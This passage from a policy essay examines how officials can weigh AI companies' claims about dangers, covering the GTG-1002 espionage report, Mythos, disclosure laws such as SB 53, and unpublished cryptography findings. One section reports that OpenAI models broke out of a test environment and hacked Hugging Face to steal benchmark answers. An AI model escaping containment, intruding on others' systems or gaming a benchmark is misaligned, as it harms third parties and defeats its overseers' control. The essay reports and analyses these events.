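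The rule is easy to abuse, because the company making the claim often supplies *L* as well. If officials accept that a model could do $1 trillion of damage, a $1 billion measure looks worthwhile at a probability of 0.1 percent. They need to check the size of the loss and whether the measure would prevent it as carefully as they check the claim.

### Congress and the espionage report

On 26 November 2025, 13 days after Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking him to testify. Anthropic had released no logs, and the estimate of how much work the AI did was Anthropic's own. Besides Anthropic's disclosures, the committee cited "public reporting", but most of that reporting relied on the same disclosures and added little evidence.

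The committee nonetheless described the attack more cautiously than Anthropic had. Anthropic said it was "largely executed without human intervention", while the committee called it "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, appeared in Amodei's place at the hearing on 17 December, according to the committee's witness list for *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025). The other three witnesses came from Google, the security company Quantum Xchange and a venture capital firm. None of the four represented a victim of the campaign or an agency that had investigated it.

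According to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, subcommittee members focused on the Anthropic report. "If we don't get this right, we're screwed," said Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee.

The hearing was a sensible response even for members who doubted Anthropic's account, because a hearing takes little effort and doesn't commit Congress to anything. But the committee missed an opportunity to seek the hackers' prompts, the best evidence of how much of the work humans did. Congressional committees can subpoena records and meet behind closed doors, so it could have requested the prompts without making them public.

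### Regulators after Mythos

Financial officials moved faster after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Bloomberg reported within days that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had called in the heads of large banks to discuss the risk. According to the Financial Times, British officials, including some from the Bank of England and the markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, held talks with the government's cybersecurity agency.

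Few outsiders had tested Mythos by the time of the meetings, and it is still uncertain how much better it is than earlier models at finding software flaws. The meetings were reasonable anyway, because a bank that fixes its software after such a warning is safer even if Mythos is no better than last year's models.

The same is true of advice that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, gave in June. The alliance warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months" for attacks using advanced AI, and told company boards to make sure their defences would hold up in a real incident, as reported in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The statement didn't name any AI companies.

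The Trump administration also made American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release, according to Platformer's July 2026 column *A big week for AI denialism*. That month, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a benchmark. Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones.

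The limits may have prevented other attacks, though nobody can count them. But an official estimating *C* in April could easily have considered the companies' lost sales and overlooked the defenders.

### Were the warnings meant to hurt open models?

When Senator Chris Murphy reacted to the espionage report with alarm, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written in their favour. The Stack also quotes LeCun's charge that Anthropic was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence". Meta had released several of these models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, so LeCun's employer also had an interest in the question.

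His charge combines a claim about evidence with a claim about motive. The evidence for the danger has grown much stronger since November 2025. Models have got into real organisations' systems during tests at several companies, and the Hugging Face attack is particularly hard to dismiss as marketing. Platformer points out that OpenAI lost control of its models and took several days to notice, and that law enforcement became involved. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but these facts don't depend on his opinion of the company.

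None of this shows what Anthropic wanted. A company can sincerely believe in a danger and also expect to profit from rules against it. Platformer reports that Anthropic has lobbied for restrictions on open models, while Amodei says the company has never advocated banning them "as a category". Both claims can be true, since many restrictions fall short of a ban.

The attacks support arguments on both sides of the debate over open models. Anthropic could watch GTG-1002 and close its accounts because Claude runs on Anthropic's servers. Nobody could have done that if the hackers had downloaded an open model. But Hugging Face could defend itself because open models were available. An official can therefore accept the whole espionage report and still oppose restrictions on open models, because the harm they do to defenders may exceed the harm they prevent.

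### "Don't believe the hype"

In June 2026 mathematicians issued the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", it advises policymakers to consult experts "rather than relying on press releases or popular reporting of mathematical results".

Reports give different numbers of supporters because people kept signing. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) counted more than 150 professors at the launch on 2 June. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* later put the number above 2,100, and it has since passed 2,600. Columbia News lists Fields Medallists Terence Tao and Peter Scholze among the supporters. Tao's support is notable because he knows these tools well.

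The declaration's working group objects to companies using particular mathematical tasks to measure a product's general reasoning, but accepts that the technology may have opened "a significant chapter" in the history of mathematics. It also asks for "significantly increased public oversight" of the industry, public computing facilities and research laboratories independent of AI companies. An official who quotes the declaration's warning about hype as a reason to do nothing is ignoring these other points.

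Press coverage made that mistake easier to make. *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, a post on the blog Silicon Reckoner, complains that journalists repeatedly presented the declaration as a product of fear, with Science calling it a "public cry for help". Anyone who relied on those articles would have missed the policy proposals, which supports the declaration's point about popular reporting.

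The working group wrote about AI as it stood in May 2026. By the end of November, AI systems had proved the Navier–Stokes theorem and, with Levent Alpöge, the Riemann hypothesis. A minister who took "hype" to mean such results were decades away would have been badly wrong. The advice to ask experts has held up much better. After OpenAI's October release, for example, Kevin Buzzard's reading showed which theorems the Lean code covered and which it didn't.

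In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026), a September column for MIT Technology Review, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argue that policymakers shouldn't let companies rush them. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Bender runs a computational linguistics laboratory at the University of Washington. They argue that the summer's claims about hacking and mathematics repeatedly proved weaker than they first appeared when specialists examined them. Their main examples, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), are that security experts blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's neglect of basic precautions, and that mathematicians who had admired OpenAI's announcement later found the results less original than they had thought.

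Both examples are weaker evidence about ability than they seem. Poor precautions explain why OpenAI's models could reach the internet, but a weak model in the same poorly secured environment wouldn't have broken into another company. OpenAI says its models found and used a previously unknown flaw. Likewise, the Navier–Stokes theorem is proved whether or not OpenAI gave enough credit to the people whose methods its system used. Learning that the company was careless or ungenerous therefore does little to reassure someone worried about what these systems can do next.

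Gebru and Bender are more convincing about responsibility. They object that phrases such as "rogue model" shift blame from the company to its product. Platformer, which takes the dangers much more seriously, agrees that laboratories are responsible for how their models behave. If a company leaves an agent unattended for days and it breaks into someone's servers, a court can hold the company liable without first deciding how intelligent the agent is.

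### What the law can make companies disclose

Officials don't have to choose between trusting a company and ignoring it, because they can also require evidence.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must notify an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from these models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This ban seems to cover exaggerating a danger as well as hiding it, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

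The definition of an incident is narrow. It includes loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. GTG-1002 happened before the law applied, but a similar campaign, with a handful of break-ins and no injuries, probably wouldn't qualify today. The Hugging Face attack might qualify under a separate category, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

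The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. Its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a large theft of personal data might count. The Commission can also demand documents and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. An evaluation is important when a claim is disputed because it can test the company's own account in the incident report.

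The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no AI-specific law to enforce, but it can investigate any company for unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

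The interest in privacy policies could be useful. Tristan Buckmaster and Mario Rodríguez Mestre both wanted to know whether an AI company had trained a model on their unpublished work, but neither could see the company's records. The FTC could require those records if it decided to investigate, though nothing published so far suggests that it has.

The US Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over false claims about AI. It accused Workado of advertising a tool as 98 percent accurate at detecting AI-written text, when a test on general writing had found 53 percent accuracy. It also took action against DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

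Advertisers must have reasonable evidence for a factual claim before they make it, so the FTC can win these cases by showing that the company had none, without proving that the product fails. This works best for specific promises to customers, such as "98 percent accurate", which are easy to test. A phrase like "the AGI era" may be too vague for anyone to prove false.

| Who | What they can compel | What the public sees |
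|---|---|---|
| California, under SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Reports of serious incidents, documents, access to models | Little, unless the Commission announces a decision |
| FTC | Documents, written answers, testimony | Complaints, settlements and occasional reports |
| Congressional committees | Documents and testimony | Open hearings, and whatever the committee releases |

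All of these can give officials much better evidence than a press release, but the public gets far less of it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the FTC keeps most of what it collects in investigations confidential. A company's competitors and critics may therefore still be arguing over a claim months after a regulator has settled it.

### Findings that are too dangerous to publish

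Secrecy is harder to avoid when the evidence could itself be used to cause harm. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic could still publish these findings because neither attack threatened any system in use.

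Outsiders could also check Anthropic's HAWK and AES results. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed, and checking that kind of result often takes experts, even if it comes with a Lean proof.

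In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

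Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced on 2 December that American companies "have disclosed discoveries" in cryptography. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that this announcement appears to contradict a separate NSA notice from the same day. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in its own notice the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

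The two descriptions are compatible if an attack is possible but still very expensive. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports something close to this. It says Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that they hadn't cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. A spy agency can also copy encrypted messages now and read them once an attack becomes affordable, so a weakness that doesn't endanger anyone's bank account this month could still expose a diplomat's 2026 messages in 2031.

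Organisations can act on this warning without knowing whether it is right. Most will eventually need to switch to post-quantum encryption because of quantum computers, so *C* is only the extra cost of switching early. For example, switching three years early might cost a company an extra $1 million and prevent $50 million in losses if the warning is right. Switching early would then be worthwhile if the warning had more than a 2 percent chance of being right. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, likewise takes the joint statement as a sign that encryption is not about to collapse, but that organisations should still hurry.

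Stopping the research is a harder choice. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because officials feared China could steal it, and that it's unclear whether all of them complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their statement, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. If she is right, *L* is small, because a pause would prevent few attacks and might delay the defenders.

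#### Who could check?

The NSA is the obvious candidate. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. The published quotations establish that companies disclosed the attacks and that the NSA takes them seriously, but not whether it has reproduced them. The NSA also breaks codes, which gives it a reason to keep a useful weakness secret. Its public warning is somewhat more credible as a result, since everyone who switches to new encryption also becomes harder for the NSA to spy on.

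Outsiders can't tell whether either company had a hint about where to look, so the two companies' separate discoveries don't support each other as strongly as they normally would. The details the companies are withholding include dates that could help rule out such a hint.

A small group of independent cryptographers with security clearance could test the claim without learning the method. Suppose the weakness makes it easier to split a large number into its two prime factors, which some common encryption relies on being hard. The cryptographers would multiply two secret primes and give the company only the product. Factoring 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm in seconds that it equals 89 × 97. If the company factored numbers several hundred digits long, that would be excellent evidence that it has something new, provided no known method could have factored them in the time allowed.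 If numbers that size still take too much computation, the cryptographers could use smaller ones and measure how fast the computation grows as the numbers get longer.

They would have to run this test in private. Publishing the challenge would reveal which kind of encryption is weak, and attackers could then aim their own AI systems at it. Zero-knowledge proofs would not avoid this problem. They can convince someone that a claim is true without revealing why, but the claim itself would still have to name the algorithm.

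The companies could also let the public check later. They could publish a hash of each dated report now, adding random text before hashing so that nobody can guess the contents, and promise to release the reports once most important systems have switched. Cryptographers could then judge how serious the weaknesses had been. The companies have not announced a release date. Without one, the public may have to wait until someone else finds and publishes the same weaknesses.
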